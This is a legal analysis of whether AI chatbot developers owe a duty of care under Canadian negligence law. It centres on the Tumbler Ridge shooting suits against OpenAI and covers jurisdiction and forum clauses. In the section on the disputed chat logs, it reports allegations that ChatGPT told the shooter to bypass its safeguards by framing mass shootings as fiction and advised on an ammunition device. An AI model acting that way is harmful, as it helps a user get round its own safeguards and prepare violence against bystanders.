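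The misfeasance theory fits Canadian law better. If ChatGPT supplied useful help with the attack, the victims would not need to rely on a general duty to rescue strangers. The therapist theory depends on law that is much less settled, and the requirement of "reasonable specificity" might not be met if the conversations did not point to the school or anyone in it.

Seven suits followed in federal court in San Francisco in April, including one for Maya. They allege that OpenAI was negligent in failing to alert the authorities and that ChatGPT was a defective product (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). Maya's San Francisco complaint alleges that OpenAI built the model GPT-4o to accept and elaborate on violent thoughts instead of challenging them. Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler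 Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI for walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

The province announced its own California suit on September 21. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the suit's allegations that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral to the RCMP and that "one telephone call" could have prevented the shooting. Before the filing, the British Columbia lawyer Kyla Lee wrote in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (2026) that the province aimed to recover its own costs, including the cost of a new school. She noted that a duty to warn is familiar in Canadian law when the defendant creates or controls a danger, but that no Canadian court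 has applied it to a technology company that identified a dangerous user. She would rather see the province pass a law requiring companies to report such threats.

### OpenAI's defence and the chat logs

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it also asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits on their merits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the free speech guarantee in the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots. It has also denied a duty to warn in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

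Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relied on California's rule for psychotherapists. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That answer would carry less weight in Canada, where a judge would be developing the common law and looking at the relationship itself. OpenAI could still point out that it never examined Van Rootselaar and had no power to detain her. The First Amendment would not apply to a claim under Canadian law in a Canadian court, though a judge could consider free expression as a matter of policy.

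The content of the conversations is also disputed. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and had advised her on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device (CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). OpenAI's reply became public on December 7 in a less redacted version of its motion, described in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

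| Disputed point | The claimants' allegation | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| The staff review in June 2025 | About 12 employees (B.C. claim) or two reviewers (California filings) wanted the police told | The threat did not meet its threshold for a report |
| ChatGPT's replies | They reinforced violent thoughts and helped with planning | ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times; the claimants quote selectively |
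| The autumn 2025 update | It made violent content easier to obtain | She disliked the new version, and her use then fell by more than 90% |
| Duty to warn | The chatbot's therapist-like role and the company's knowledge created one | None existed |

No court has made findings on these points. Both accounts of the replies could be true, because a chatbot that refuses 1,800 requests may still answer others. A judge would consider what it told her when it did answer, and whether that made an attack more likely. The number of refusals might even help the claimants prove foreseeability, since it suggests that the system repeatedly detected dangerous requests from the same person.

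On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs. She found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons to keep them sealed, and neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She allowed narrow redactions, including for tactical advice and guidance on making weapons. CP24 reports that she described ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue". Her order concerned public access to court records and did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

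### Why bystanders have a harder case than users

A company that owes its users a duty of care does not automatically owe one to everybody they might hurt. The boy in claim A has an account, exchanged messages with the chatbot and may have relied on it, while the bystander did none of these things. A duty to her could also conflict with the company's obligations to the user, who may expect it to keep his conversations private. She belongs to a group that could include anyone he meets, whereas the women in *Doe* lived in particular apartments in a particular neighbourhood.

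None of the situations in *Childs* easily fits a victim harmed by a chatbot's user. The company did not invite her into any danger, and its power to close the user's account is not like a parent's or teacher's supervision of a child. She would have to argue that offering a chatbot to the public carries responsibilities to the public, as running a bar does. *Stewart* is her best authority, but the bar there had sold the alcohol that made the driver dangerous. If the chatbot encouraged the user's plans, she can argue that the same fault endangered them both. If it refused to help and urged him to see a doctor, the company looks more like the hosts in *Childs*, who had not made their guest dangerous.

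She could also rely on OpenAI's statement in April 2026 that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Having promised this, the company would struggle to argue that nobody expects it to monitor users for the public's benefit. But the bystander had probably never read the policy, and a court might worry that basing a duty on it would encourage companies to promise less or stop monitoring users. The promise would also not help a claimant complaining about an earlier decision, such as OpenAI's in June 2025.

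The bystander in claim C would probably fail to establish a duty if the only facts were that an automated system had flagged talk of violence and there was no evidence that the chatbot encouraged the attack. Her claim would be considerably stronger if staff had read the conversations, judged the threat credible and known roughly where the user meant to strike. A judge might then let the claim go to trial, though a Canadian court would still have to go further than *Smith v Jones* to find a duty. She would have a stronger claim if she could challenge the product itself. The Danforth victims had no dealings with Smith & Wesson, yet the Ontario courts allowed their claim to proceed because it challenged the gun's design. A bystander with evidence that a chatbot helped to plan an attack could make the same kind of claim without having to prove that the company should have called the police.

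## Policy reasons for refusing or limiting a duty

The boy in claim A can probably prove foreseeability and proximity. The company's last argument against a duty of care would then be policy. The judge would consider how a duty would affect other users, other companies, the courts and taxpayers.

Chamberlain explains in *Of Car Thieves, Optical Illusions, and Social Hosts* (2025) that foreseeability became so easy to prove after *Anns* that judges decided most new duties at the second stage, on policy. Since *Cooper*, the Supreme Court has become most likely to reject a duty for lack of proximity. She cites a 2018 count of cases applying the Anns/Cooper test, in which courts upheld a duty in 42%, rejected one on proximity in 37% and on policy in 32%.

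Those figures add up to 111%, so some cases must be counted twice, probably because judges often give policy as a second reason for refusing a duty. This happened in *Cooper* and in a 2006 case where the Court of Appeal for Ontario held that the province owed individuals no duty to prevent the spread of West Nile virus, and that policy would have ruled out a duty even if the relationship had been close enough. If every case either upheld or rejected a duty, at most 58% rejected one. Since 37% failed on proximity, policy alone was decisive in at most 21%, or a third of the cases that got past proximity. The true share may be much lower, but a developer would still have reason to argue that policy rules out a duty.

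### Real harm, not speculation

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Hill v. Hamilton-Wentworth Regional Police Services Board* (2007) shows how much proof a policy argument needs. Police suspected Jason Hill, an Indigenous man, of ten robberies. They showed witnesses a photo lineup of Hill and 11 white men. They also had information pointing to two Hispanic men. Hill spent more than 20 months in jail for a robbery he had not committed, and sued the police for negligent investigation.

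Two attorneys general and several police associations gave six policy reasons why police should not owe suspects a duty of care. Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for six of the nine judges, required "a real potential for negative consequences" before policy could defeat a duty, and found none of the six reasons convincing. Studies before the Court did not show that the risk of lawsuits made police investigate less effectively, and she thought some extra caution was "not necessarily a bad thing". Quebec and Ontario had allowed such claims for years without a flood of litigation. The Court recognised the duty, but Hill, the suspect who sued, lost because the officers had met the standards of the time.

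A developer would need similar evidence, such as testimony from insurers, internal records of products it had withdrawn, or studies of places where companies already face liability. It would rarely have such evidence on a motion to strike, which is why the court in *Haskett* warned against deciding policy questions so early.

### Indeterminate liability

Developers could argue that a duty of care would expose them to indeterminate liability, an argument with a long record of success, at least against claims for financial loss. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The Supreme Court of Canada made that concern central to claims over careless statements in *Hercules Managements Ltd. v. Ernst & Young* (1997).

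Hercules and other investors held shares in two mortgage-lending companies that went into receivership in 1984. They sued the auditors, claiming that careless reports had led them to put in more money and to misjudge the investments they already had. Justice La Forest accepted that the auditors owed them a prima facie duty because the shareholders' reliance on the reports was both foreseeable and reasonable. But the same would be true of lenders, takeover bidders and many others. To keep liability within bounds, he asked whether the defendant knew the claimant or the class of claimants, and whether the claimant had used the statement for its intended purpose. The auditors knew who the shareholders were, but the claim failed because they had written the reports to help shareholders as a group oversee management, not to guide personal investments.

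Since *Livent*, judges have considered the purpose of a statement mainly under proximity, and the woman in claim B would probably lose there. Her case still shows why the problem arises. Suppose a million people ask the same tax question and receive the same wrong answer:

- If 1% act on it and lose $2,000 each, the total is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × $2,000 = $20 million.
- If 10% act on it and lose $40,000 each, the total is 1,000,000 × 0.10 × $40,000 = $4 billion.

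The company makes the same mistake in both cases, but its liability is 200 times greater in the second. The difference depends on the users' wealth and what they do with the answer, neither of which the company can predict. Users may also pass the answer on to relatives or clients, or rely on it again a year later.

Suppose a design fault affects a million teenage users and 50 of them suffer serious bodily injuries worth $2 million each. The company owes $100 million, five times the lower tax figure. But this liability has limits that the tax claims lack. Each claimant must have used the product and suffered a bodily injury that the fault caused, and nobody can spread that injury to others by forwarding a message. OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning does not remove these limits, because it measures how many people are at risk, not how many a company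 has carelessly injured.

Very large liability is therefore not necessarily indeterminate. Lerners' *Auditors' Liability to Third Parties* (2014) makes this point about Castor Holdings, an investment bank whose financial statements bore no resemblance to reality. The auditors had prepared the statements for several purposes, including raising finance, so the *Hercules* approach could expand their liability. The law firm Siskinds notes that *Livent* involved a single claimant and a loss of fixed value.

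A developer's control over how many people use its service might also matter. In *R v Imperial Tobacco* (2011), tobacco companies claimed that the federal government had given careless advice about low-tar cigarettes. The Supreme Court thought liability would be indeterminate partly because the government had no control over how many people smoked them. A company that runs its own chatbot can restrict accounts, and usually earns more as it gains users. A developer has much less control over how many people use a model once its weights can be downloaded.

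La Forest considered the objection that these fears are exaggerated because a claimant must still prove carelessness and reliance. He replied that an easily established duty would encourage people to sue even if most of them lost, and that auditors and courts would bear the cost. That is a fair concern when an AI system gives a million answers about tax. It is weaker for bodily injury, because La Forest also explained that people can always reasonably expect others to take care not to injure them, unless they have voluntarily accepted the risk.

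### Discouraging useful products

An AI developer could argue that a duty of care would make chatbots more expensive, slower to improve and less willing to discuss difficult subjects. A teenager who finds it easier to confide in software than in a parent might lose that outlet if the developer treated every sad conversation as a legal risk.

Scholars had the same debate about auditors, and La Forest set out both sides in *Hercules*. Howard Wiener argued that the threat of liability would encourage accurate reports. Brian Cheffins expected insurance premiums to rise, firms to spend more on drafting exclusion clauses, and some smaller firms to close. Ivan Ivankovich added that audits would take longer and that people who had not paid for them would become less careful. La Forest agreed that deterrence was important, but thought the harm from unlimited liability outweighed it.

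Recent writers on AI disagree in much the same way. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers do not bear the full cost of the dangers they create. He would go beyond negligence by imposing strict liability and punitive damages for some risks. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers could volunteer for certification by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from liability when customers misuse their models. His plan is closer to claim C than to claim A, in which the boy complains about the product itself rather than another person's misuse of it. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes dividing fault among developers, deployers and users, which could reduce a developer's share of the damages without removing its duty.

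Weil and Ball both propose changes to the law, and neither proposal shows how an ordinary negligence duty would affect Canadian users. Under *Hamilton-Wentworth*, a judge would want evidence of that effect. OpenAI has kept releasing models with dozens of American claims pending, so it would be hard to argue that lawsuits stop development altogether. But those releases do not show which features it held back, or whether smaller companies could bear the same legal risk.

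The argument that liability would make chatbots overcautious is more convincing, because companies can respond to liability by making their chatbots refuse to help. But this argument mostly concerns the standard of care. A judge deciding whether a design was careless considers its usefulness, including its value to distressed people, and can find that a reasonable company would have let the chatbot continue the conversation. Refusing to recognise any duty would also protect a company that had ignored an inexpensive and effective safeguard.

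### Freedom of expression

OpenAI's First Amendment defence in California depends on a rule that Canada does not share. In *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court treated a state court's award of damages in a private lawsuit as government action, so the constitutional protection of speech applied to it. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *RWDSU v Dolphin Delivery* (1986) that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms restrains governments, and that a court order in a private dispute does not by itself make the Charter apply.

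Charter values still influence private law, because judges should develop the common law consistently with them. In *Hill v Church of Scientology* (1995), a defamation case, the Supreme Court placed the burden on the party alleging that the common law conflicts with those values, and it declined to adopt the American rule from *Sullivan*. In *Grant v Torstar* (2009), however, it created a new defence for responsible communication on matters of public interest. A developer could ask a court to take similar care in defining its duty, though it could not simply plead a constitutional right to be free from the claim.

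The developer would first have to explain whose expression is at stake. The chatbot has no Charter rights. The developer might say that it expresses itself through its choice of training methods and instructions, but it does not know what the model will write. Its stronger argument would be that users have an interest in asking about anything, including suicide and violence. McIntyre reports that OpenAI compares conversations with chatbots to books and video games. The comparison works well for a novelist researching a murder but poorly for weeks of replies written for one distressed 16-year-old, because a book's text does not change in response to what a reader confides.

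Charter values can also support a duty. In *Hamilton-Wentworth*, the Supreme Court of Canada thought a duty to suspects was consistent with the Charter's emphasis on liberty and fair process. The boy could point to the Charter's protection of life and security of the person. A judge would probably take free expression into account when deciding what reasonable care requires. A company might have to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm, but not from discussing it. Age checks and warnings would restrict even less speech, but checks that required identification could deter adults who want to ask sensitive questions anonymously.

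### Privacy and monitoring

A duty to notice danger could lead companies to read more of what users write. Users discuss their health, marriages and crimes with chatbots, and many would object to staff reading those conversations, even for a good reason. In *Childs*, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to make party hosts monitor how much their guests drank, and a company might argue that monitoring conversations is far more intrusive.

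Much of claim A does not raise this problem, because the company could make most of the changes the boy wants without any employee reading his conversations. The bystander's complaint in claim C does raise it, because the company could not have warned anyone without identifying a particular user.

The definition of knowledge would also affect how companies behave. If a company owes a duty only when it actually knows about a threat, it can reduce its legal risk by not looking for threats. If it also owes one when it ought to have known, it has a reason to search every conversation. A judge could require companies that already monitor to act carefully on what they find, but that would favour those that choose not to monitor. No version of a duty to warn avoids this difficulty entirely, but a duty covering the chatbot's design avoids more of it, since a company could not escape that duty by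 choosing not to monitor conversations.

More monitoring would also mean more mistakes. If a system covered 10 million Canadian accounts and wrongly flagged one in every 10,000, it would flag 1,000 harmless users. Reporting them all to the police could do serious damage. In *Young v Bella* (2006), staff at Memorial University in Newfoundland mistook a textbook case study attached to a student's term paper for a confession of child abuse and reported her. The Supreme Court restored a jury award of $839,400 against the university. A chatbot company under pressure to report threats would therefore have a legal reason to check each threat before reporting it.

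Canadian privacy law permits a warning in a real emergency. Under section 7(3)(e) of the federal private-sector statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), a company may disclose personal information without consent to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. If the individual whose information it disclosed is alive, the company must inform that individual in writing without delay. Section 7(3)(d) also lets a company report information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have their own private-sector privacy laws, but PIPEDA generally covers information that crosses a border.

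A company with strong evidence of an imminent attack could not cite PIPEDA as its reason for failing to disclose it. But the word "may" permits disclosure and does not require it. The exception is also unlikely to cover a vague flag for "talk of violence", because the company would have to identify an emergency and someone who needed the information. A duty of care that required disclosure in weaker cases would conflict with the statute, and a judge could not resolve that conflict in the bystander's favour.

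Karadeglija (2026), in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, reports that the federal government introduced a long-awaited privacy bill in June 2026. PIPEDA, including section 7(3)(e), continues to govern disclosures unless Parliament passes a replacement and brings it into force. For claim C, the most important change a new statute could make is to replace "may disclose" with "must disclose". A judge would still have to decide whether a breach of that obligation gave the victim a claim in negligence, because in Canada breaking a statute does not automatically do so.

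### Should judges or legislatures set the rules?

A developer could argue that courts should leave AI safety to Parliament and the provinces. A judge hears one dispute at a time, on evidence that the parties choose, often years after the events. Legislators can consult engineers, psychiatrists and users, then make the same rules for every company in advance. They can also set numerical limits, such as a deadline for reviewing flagged accounts, that a judge would struggle to justify from general principles.

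Some scholars support judicial restraint in related areas. *Judicial Activism in the Supreme Court of Canada* criticises the Court for imposing special obligations on public authorities without supporting government, judicial or academic analysis. UBC Wiki lists economic freedom and a moderate role for courts among the reasons to restrict duties. In the West Nile case, for example, a duty to protect each resident from mosquitoes would have drawn judges into decisions about how a province spends its public health budget.

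Those arguments are weaker when the defendant is a private company, because a judge who decided claim A would not be allocating public money or overriding an elected government's priorities. Judges have also been deciding whether manufacturers took reasonable care since 1932, in industries they understood no better than they understand AI. In *Hamilton-Wentworth*, the majority observed that courts regularly review the work of doctors and lawyers without second-guessing every reasonable exercise of discretion.

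The duty would require reasonable care, not a particular age check or safety filter, and expert witnesses could explain what a reasonable developer would have done. Parliament or a province could later replace a judge's rule with a more detailed one. If judges wait for legislation, people injured in the meantime may have no remedy, which was part of the majority's reasoning in *Hamilton-Wentworth*.

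The case for leaving the matter to legislators is stronger for claim C. A general duty to report dangerous users would need rules on who receives the reports, how certain a company must be before reporting, how long it keeps the data and what happens to people it wrongly accuses. A judge could decide that one company had mishandled an obvious threat, but designing a reporting system for the whole industry would be much harder. Whether a new regulator would make a negligence duty unnecessary depends largely on what happens to Bill C-34.

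### Narrowing the duty

As Lord Wilberforce recognised in *Anns*, a judge can limit a duty to certain kinds of harm instead of refusing it altogether. Three possible limits would affect the test cases differently.

| Limit on the duty | Claim A: the injured boy | Claim B: the woman who lost $40,000 | Claim C: the attacked bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury only | Covered | Excluded | Not excluded, but she must still prove proximity |
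| Known vulnerable users only | Covered if the company knew of his age or distress | Excluded unless she was vulnerable and the company knew it | Excluded, because she was not a user |
| The developer's own service only | Covered, but not if he had used another company's study app | Not excluded, but she must still prove an undertaking about tax | Not excluded, but she must still prove proximity |

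A duty limited to physical injury would remove most of the concern about indeterminate liability. But it would be hard to defend as a complete rule because Canadian law also compensates mental injury. In *Saadati v Moorhead* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a claimant need not prove a recognised psychiatric illness, though ordinary upset is not enough. A user who lost touch with reality for weeks might have a serious mental injury without any physical injury. A judge could include such injuries and exclude purely financial loss, but claim B would still fall outside the duty.

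Limiting the duty to users whom the company knows to be vulnerable would address its complaint that it cannot watch everyone. This limit suits claims that staff mishandled a crisis they had noticed. It suits design claims poorly, because manufacturers must consider foreseeable users whom they will never identify. A company that knows teenagers use its chatbot should not avoid a duty to a teenage user by failing to ask his age. A judge could reduce that problem by including users whose vulnerability the company ought to have recognised, but this would encourage more monitoring.

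The reason for limiting the duty to a developer's own service is that the developer controls that service. But a strict limit would protect a developer that sold a dangerously flawed model to a study app and concealed the test results. A better rule would cover the developer's own service first and leave other businesses' products to later cases, in which a judge could examine what the developer knew and what it had told its customers.

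A judge could combine these limits and hold that a developer owes users of its own chatbot a duty to take reasonable care not to cause them physical or serious mental injury. That duty would cover the boy and exclude the woman's financial loss. It would not settle whether the company owed the bystander a duty.

Making the duty much narrower than that would limit its use in later cases. Chamberlain argues that a duty of care should let people know in advance which relationships can lead to liability, and that it loses value as a precedent if judges tie it too closely to the facts of one case. A court could decide the boy's claim by recognising a duty owed only to 16-year-olds who confide in a chatbot for several weeks, but a developer designing its next model would learn very little from that ruling.

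## Bringing a claim against a foreign developer in a Canadian court

Before a Canadian judge can decide whether a foreign developer owes a duty of care, the claimant has to sue the company in a Canadian court and overcome any objections to the case being heard there. Most of the best-known chatbot companies are American. A foreign company will usually begin by challenging jurisdiction, the court's authority to hear the claim against it. It has to do this early, because a defendant that argues the merits is normally treated as accepting the court's authority. It can also argue that another country's courts would be more suitable, or that the user agreed to sue elsewhere. If those arguments fail, the company can ask the judge to strike the claim on the ground that it owed the user no duty of care.

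Deciding where a case should be heard can take years. Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024 over its use of their articles to train ChatGPT. Two years later, the parties had argued only about where the case should be heard.

### When a province's courts have jurisdiction

The leading case is *Club Resorts v Van Breda* (2012). Morgan Van Breda, who had been living in Ontario, was catastrophically injured when exercise equipment collapsed at a Cuban resort, and she sued the resort's manager in Ontario. The Supreme Court of Canada let the case proceed there. It held that a court needs a "real and substantial connection" to the dispute and listed four factors that create a presumption of that connection in tort cases (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence).

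| Connecting factor | Claim A, if the boy lives in Ontario |
|---|---|
| The defendant is domiciled or resident in the province | Unlikely to help him against an American company |
| The defendant carries on business there | The company offers accounts and sells subscriptions to people in Ontario |
| The defendant committed the tort there | He used the chatbot and harmed himself there |
| Someone made a contract connected with the dispute there | He accepted the company's terms there, although he is a minor |

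One factor is enough, and at this stage the claimant needs only a good arguable case that it applies. The company can rebut the presumption by showing the connection is weak. Ontario judges must do this analysis. According to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal Summaries* (2026), a judge erred this year when he declined jurisdiction over a royalty dispute without applying *Van Breda*.

Suffering harm in a province is not a connecting factor by itself, because otherwise people injured abroad could sue at home whenever they still felt the effects there. But courts often treat negligence as taking place where the injury happens. In *Moran v Pyle National* (1973), a man in Saskatchewan received a fatal electric shock from a light bulb made outside the province. The Supreme Court held that Saskatchewan's courts could hear his family's claim, because a manufacturer that puts a product into the normal channels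 of trade can foresee where people will use it. A company that opens accounts for Canadians can foresee use in Canada even more easily, so it does not matter that its engineers trained the model in California.

The same factor should help the other two claimants. For careless statements, Ontario courts look at where the claimant received the information or acted on it. The woman in claim B could therefore sue in the province where she read the tax answer and filed her return. The bystander in claim C suffered her injury where the attack took place, and the company would probably have known roughly where its user lived.

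British Columbia sets out its rules on jurisdiction in the Court Jurisdiction and Proceedings Transfer Act. Section 10 lists circumstances in which courts presume a real and substantial connection to the province. They include claims about a tort committed in the province, a business carried on there, and some consumer contracts that result from the seller soliciting business there. A claimant can also prove a connection in other ways. Under section 6, a court may hear a case it would otherwise have no authority over if the claimant cannot sue elsewhere or cannot reasonably be expected to.

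### What connected OpenAI to Ontario

The publishers' case against OpenAI is the main Canadian authority on suing an American AI developer. The publishers allege copyright infringement, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, and say OpenAI got around technical protections on their websites. OpenAI pointed out that it had no physical presence in Canada, as Stephens recounts in *No Surprise*.

In *Van Breda*, the Supreme Court of Canada said that carrying on business in a province normally requires an actual presence there, and that a website people there can visit is not enough. It left open whether online trade could be enough. In November 2025, Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court ruled that she had jurisdiction over some of OpenAI's operating companies. Sookman (2025), who criticises parts of her reasoning, explains that she found, based on online activity alone, that they carried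 on business in Ontario. She relied on *Google v Equustek* (2017), in which the British Columbia courts had found that Google did business in the province through its search and advertising services.

The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on November 13, 2026, in reasons that Sookman attributes to Justice B.W. Miller. The publishers can now pursue their claims in Ontario, though neither court decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

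National Law Review's *No Office, No Problem* (2026) interprets the 2025 decision to mean that Canadian courts may assert jurisdiction over a company whose products affect Canadian users. That is probably too broad, since *Van Breda* requires more than an effect. A developer that published a model's weights from abroad, with no Canadian accounts or customers, would have a much better argument against jurisdiction than OpenAI did. The injured person would probably have to rely on *Moran* and show that the developer should have expected people in the province to use the model.

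For a company that runs its own chatbot, however, the ruling should carry over well to negligence, where the company's business in the province may be even more closely connected to the dispute. Under *Van Breda*, a company can rebut the presumption by showing that this business is unrelated to the dispute. OpenAI could at least argue that collecting articles to train a model is a different activity from selling ChatGPT in Ontario. That argument would not work against a user injured by ChatGPT, because his claim is about the service OpenAI offers in Ontario.

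A copyright ruling in Meta's favour should not be much of an obstacle to negligence claimants either. On November 24, 2026, the Federal Court struck out a proposed class action by four authors because Meta had copied their books and trained its Llama models in the United States. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that similar suits continue in British Columbia and Quebec, where Meta made the same argument in October. The location of the training matters in those cases because Canada's Copyright Act covers infringement in Canada, whereas a negligence claim over an injury in Canada can be based on carelessness abroad.

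The claimant has to choose the right defendants. OpenAI is a group of companies, and Justice Kimmel did not accept jurisdiction over all of them. A user may not know which company trained the model, which runs the service and which holds the money, so he would be wise to name every company that plausibly had a role and expect some to be removed.

### Whether another country's courts would be better

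A court with jurisdiction can still decline to hear a case under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens* (Latin for "inconvenient forum"). In Canada the defendant must show that another court is clearly more appropriate. Judges consider where the witnesses and evidence are, which law applies, what the case would cost in each place, whether related lawsuits might produce conflicting results, and whether the winner could enforce a judgment. Section 11 of British Columbia's statute lists similar factors.

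OpenAI made this argument against the publishers too, but Justice Kimmel was not persuaded that the United States was clearly the more appropriate forum. Carters' *Jurisdictional Ruling Opens Door for Canadian Copyright Claims Against AI Companies* (2026) mentions the governing law, the fact that the publishers and their losses were Canadian, and modern tools that make it easier to litigate at a distance.

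The applicable law would also be a strong point for an injured user. Since *Tolofson v Jensen* (1994), Canadian courts have generally applied the law of the place where the tort occurred. If the boy harmed himself in Ontario, Ontario law would normally govern whether the company owed him a duty, and an Ontario judge is better placed than a Californian one to apply the Anns/Cooper test.

### OpenAI's argument for British Columbia

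In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI took the opposite position. The victims had sued in California, its home state, and in September 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court there to send the lawsuits to Canada. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argued that the police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation were in British Columbia, where a California court could not compel witnesses to testify. OpenAI also wrote that British Columbia's courts and jurors were "best suited" to assess the province's law and public policy, Weichel reports. In its view, the province's interest in understanding the shooting far outweighed California's general interest in regulating companies based there.

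The individual claimants replied on November 5 that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the shooter's account was in California. They also objected that some families could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, according to McIntyre. The provincial government's decision to sue in California weakens OpenAI's argument based on the province's interests.

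OpenAI gets some help from *Piper Aircraft v Reyno* (1981), in which the US Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less deference than a local claimant's. The court also held that less generous foreign law is not normally a reason to keep a case, unless the remedy abroad is so inadequate that it amounts to no remedy at all. The families of children who died could argue that an award of funeral costs comes close to no remedy. Survivors with lifelong injuries would find this harder to argue, since British Columbia allows them to claim substantial damages.

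Judge Corley does not appear to have ruled on these motions by early December 2026. Her December 3 order concerned the chat logs, not where the cases belong. She rejected OpenAI's "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law, noting that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest, CP24 reports. The order suggests that she expects specifics when a company relies on Canadian interests.

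If the American judge sends the cases to British Columbia, a Canadian judge may have to decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care. American judges often attach conditions to such an order, for example that the defendant accept the foreign court's authority and not argue that the claimants sued too late. If the American judge keeps the cases, she might still have to apply British Columbia law to some issues, and could then be among the first judges to consider how the Anns/Cooper test applies to an AI developer. Canadian courts could find her reasoning useful but would not have to follow it.

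OpenAI's position could also matter to Canadians unconnected to Tumbler Ridge. Its argument in one case would not automatically bind it in another, and other developers have made no such argument. But if the boy in claim A had used ChatGPT in Vancouver and sued there, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that California is clearly the more appropriate forum after saying that British Columbia's courts should hear claims about ChatGPT's effects in that province. It could answer that Tumbler Ridge involves local policing, schools and firearms rules, whereas his case depends on design decisions made in San Francisco. That difference is real, but his family, his doctors and most of the evidence about his injury would be in British Columbia.

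A claimant who wins in Canada may also have to enforce the judgment where the company keeps its assets. California has a statute for recognising foreign money judgments, so enforcement there should be possible, but the company would have another chance to object.

### Clauses that send users elsewhere

Many online services have terms that require users to sue in a particular court (a forum selection clause) or take disputes to a private arbitrator (an arbitration clause). For example, PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* quotes a version of the terms for xAI's chatbot Grok, effective from April 2026, that requires users to bring disputes in certain courts in Texas. An American court refused to apply xAI's clauses to a man who said he had never received notice of them.

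In Canada, consumers may escape a forum clause even if they clicked "agree". Deborah Douez, a British Columbia resident, sued Facebook for using her name and picture in advertisements without her consent. Facebook's terms required disputes to be heard in California, but in *Douez v Facebook* (2017) the Supreme Court of Canada refused by four to three to enforce the clause. Courts normally hold commercial parties to such a clause unless there is "strong cause" not to. Three of the four majority judges thought consumer contracts called for a more flexible approach. They relied on the gross inequality of bargaining power and on the importance of privacy, which they treated as a quasi-constitutional right. Justice Abella, the fourth, considered the clause unenforceable from the start.

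*Douez* would help a chatbot user, but it does not defeat every forum selection clause in a consumer contract. The boy could argue that the public has at least as strong an interest in protecting children from serious injury as in protecting privacy. More simply, he could argue that the contract does not bind him because he is a minor. The woman in claim B is an adult with a financial loss, so a judge might be more willing to make her sue in California. She could reply that nobody would sue in another country over $40,000, and that the company wrote all the terms.

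The cost of arbitration was central in *Uber v Heller* (2020). David Heller, an Uber Eats driver in Ontario, wanted to bring a class action claiming that drivers were employees. His contract required arbitration in the Netherlands, and starting it would have cost about US$14,500, close to what he earned in a year. The Supreme Court found the arbitration clause unconscionable and let him go to court. Companies can respond by offering cheap, local arbitration. In *Williams v Amazon.com* (2023), the British Columbia Court of Appeal sent much of a shopper's proposed class action to arbitration, finding Amazon's arbitration clause neither unconscionable nor contrary to public policy.

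Provincial statutes can protect consumers more reliably than a case-by-case argument about fairness. Ontario's Consumer Protection Act, 2002 generally lets consumers go to court despite an arbitration clause, although users with free accounts might again have to show that the Act covers them. In Quebec, a company cannot hold a consumer to an agreement to give up the jurisdiction of the Quebec courts.

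None of this affects the bystander in claim C. She has the weakest argument for a duty of care, but she never accepted the company's terms, so she is not bound by any clause requiring her to bring her claim elsewhere. The publishers' case did not test such a clause against consumers. According to *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), a summary by the publishers' own lawyers, OpenAI did not rely on an arbitration clause.

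### The motion to strike

Once a Canadian court has accepted jurisdiction, the developer can move to strike the claim. The Supreme Court explained the modern approach in *R v Imperial Tobacco* (2011), in which it struck out the tobacco companies' claims against the federal government. The judge should assume that the facts the claimant alleges are true, unless they are manifestly incapable of proof, and err on the side of letting a novel but arguable claim go to trial. The Court gave *Donoghue v Stevenson* as an example of an unlikely claim that changed the law.

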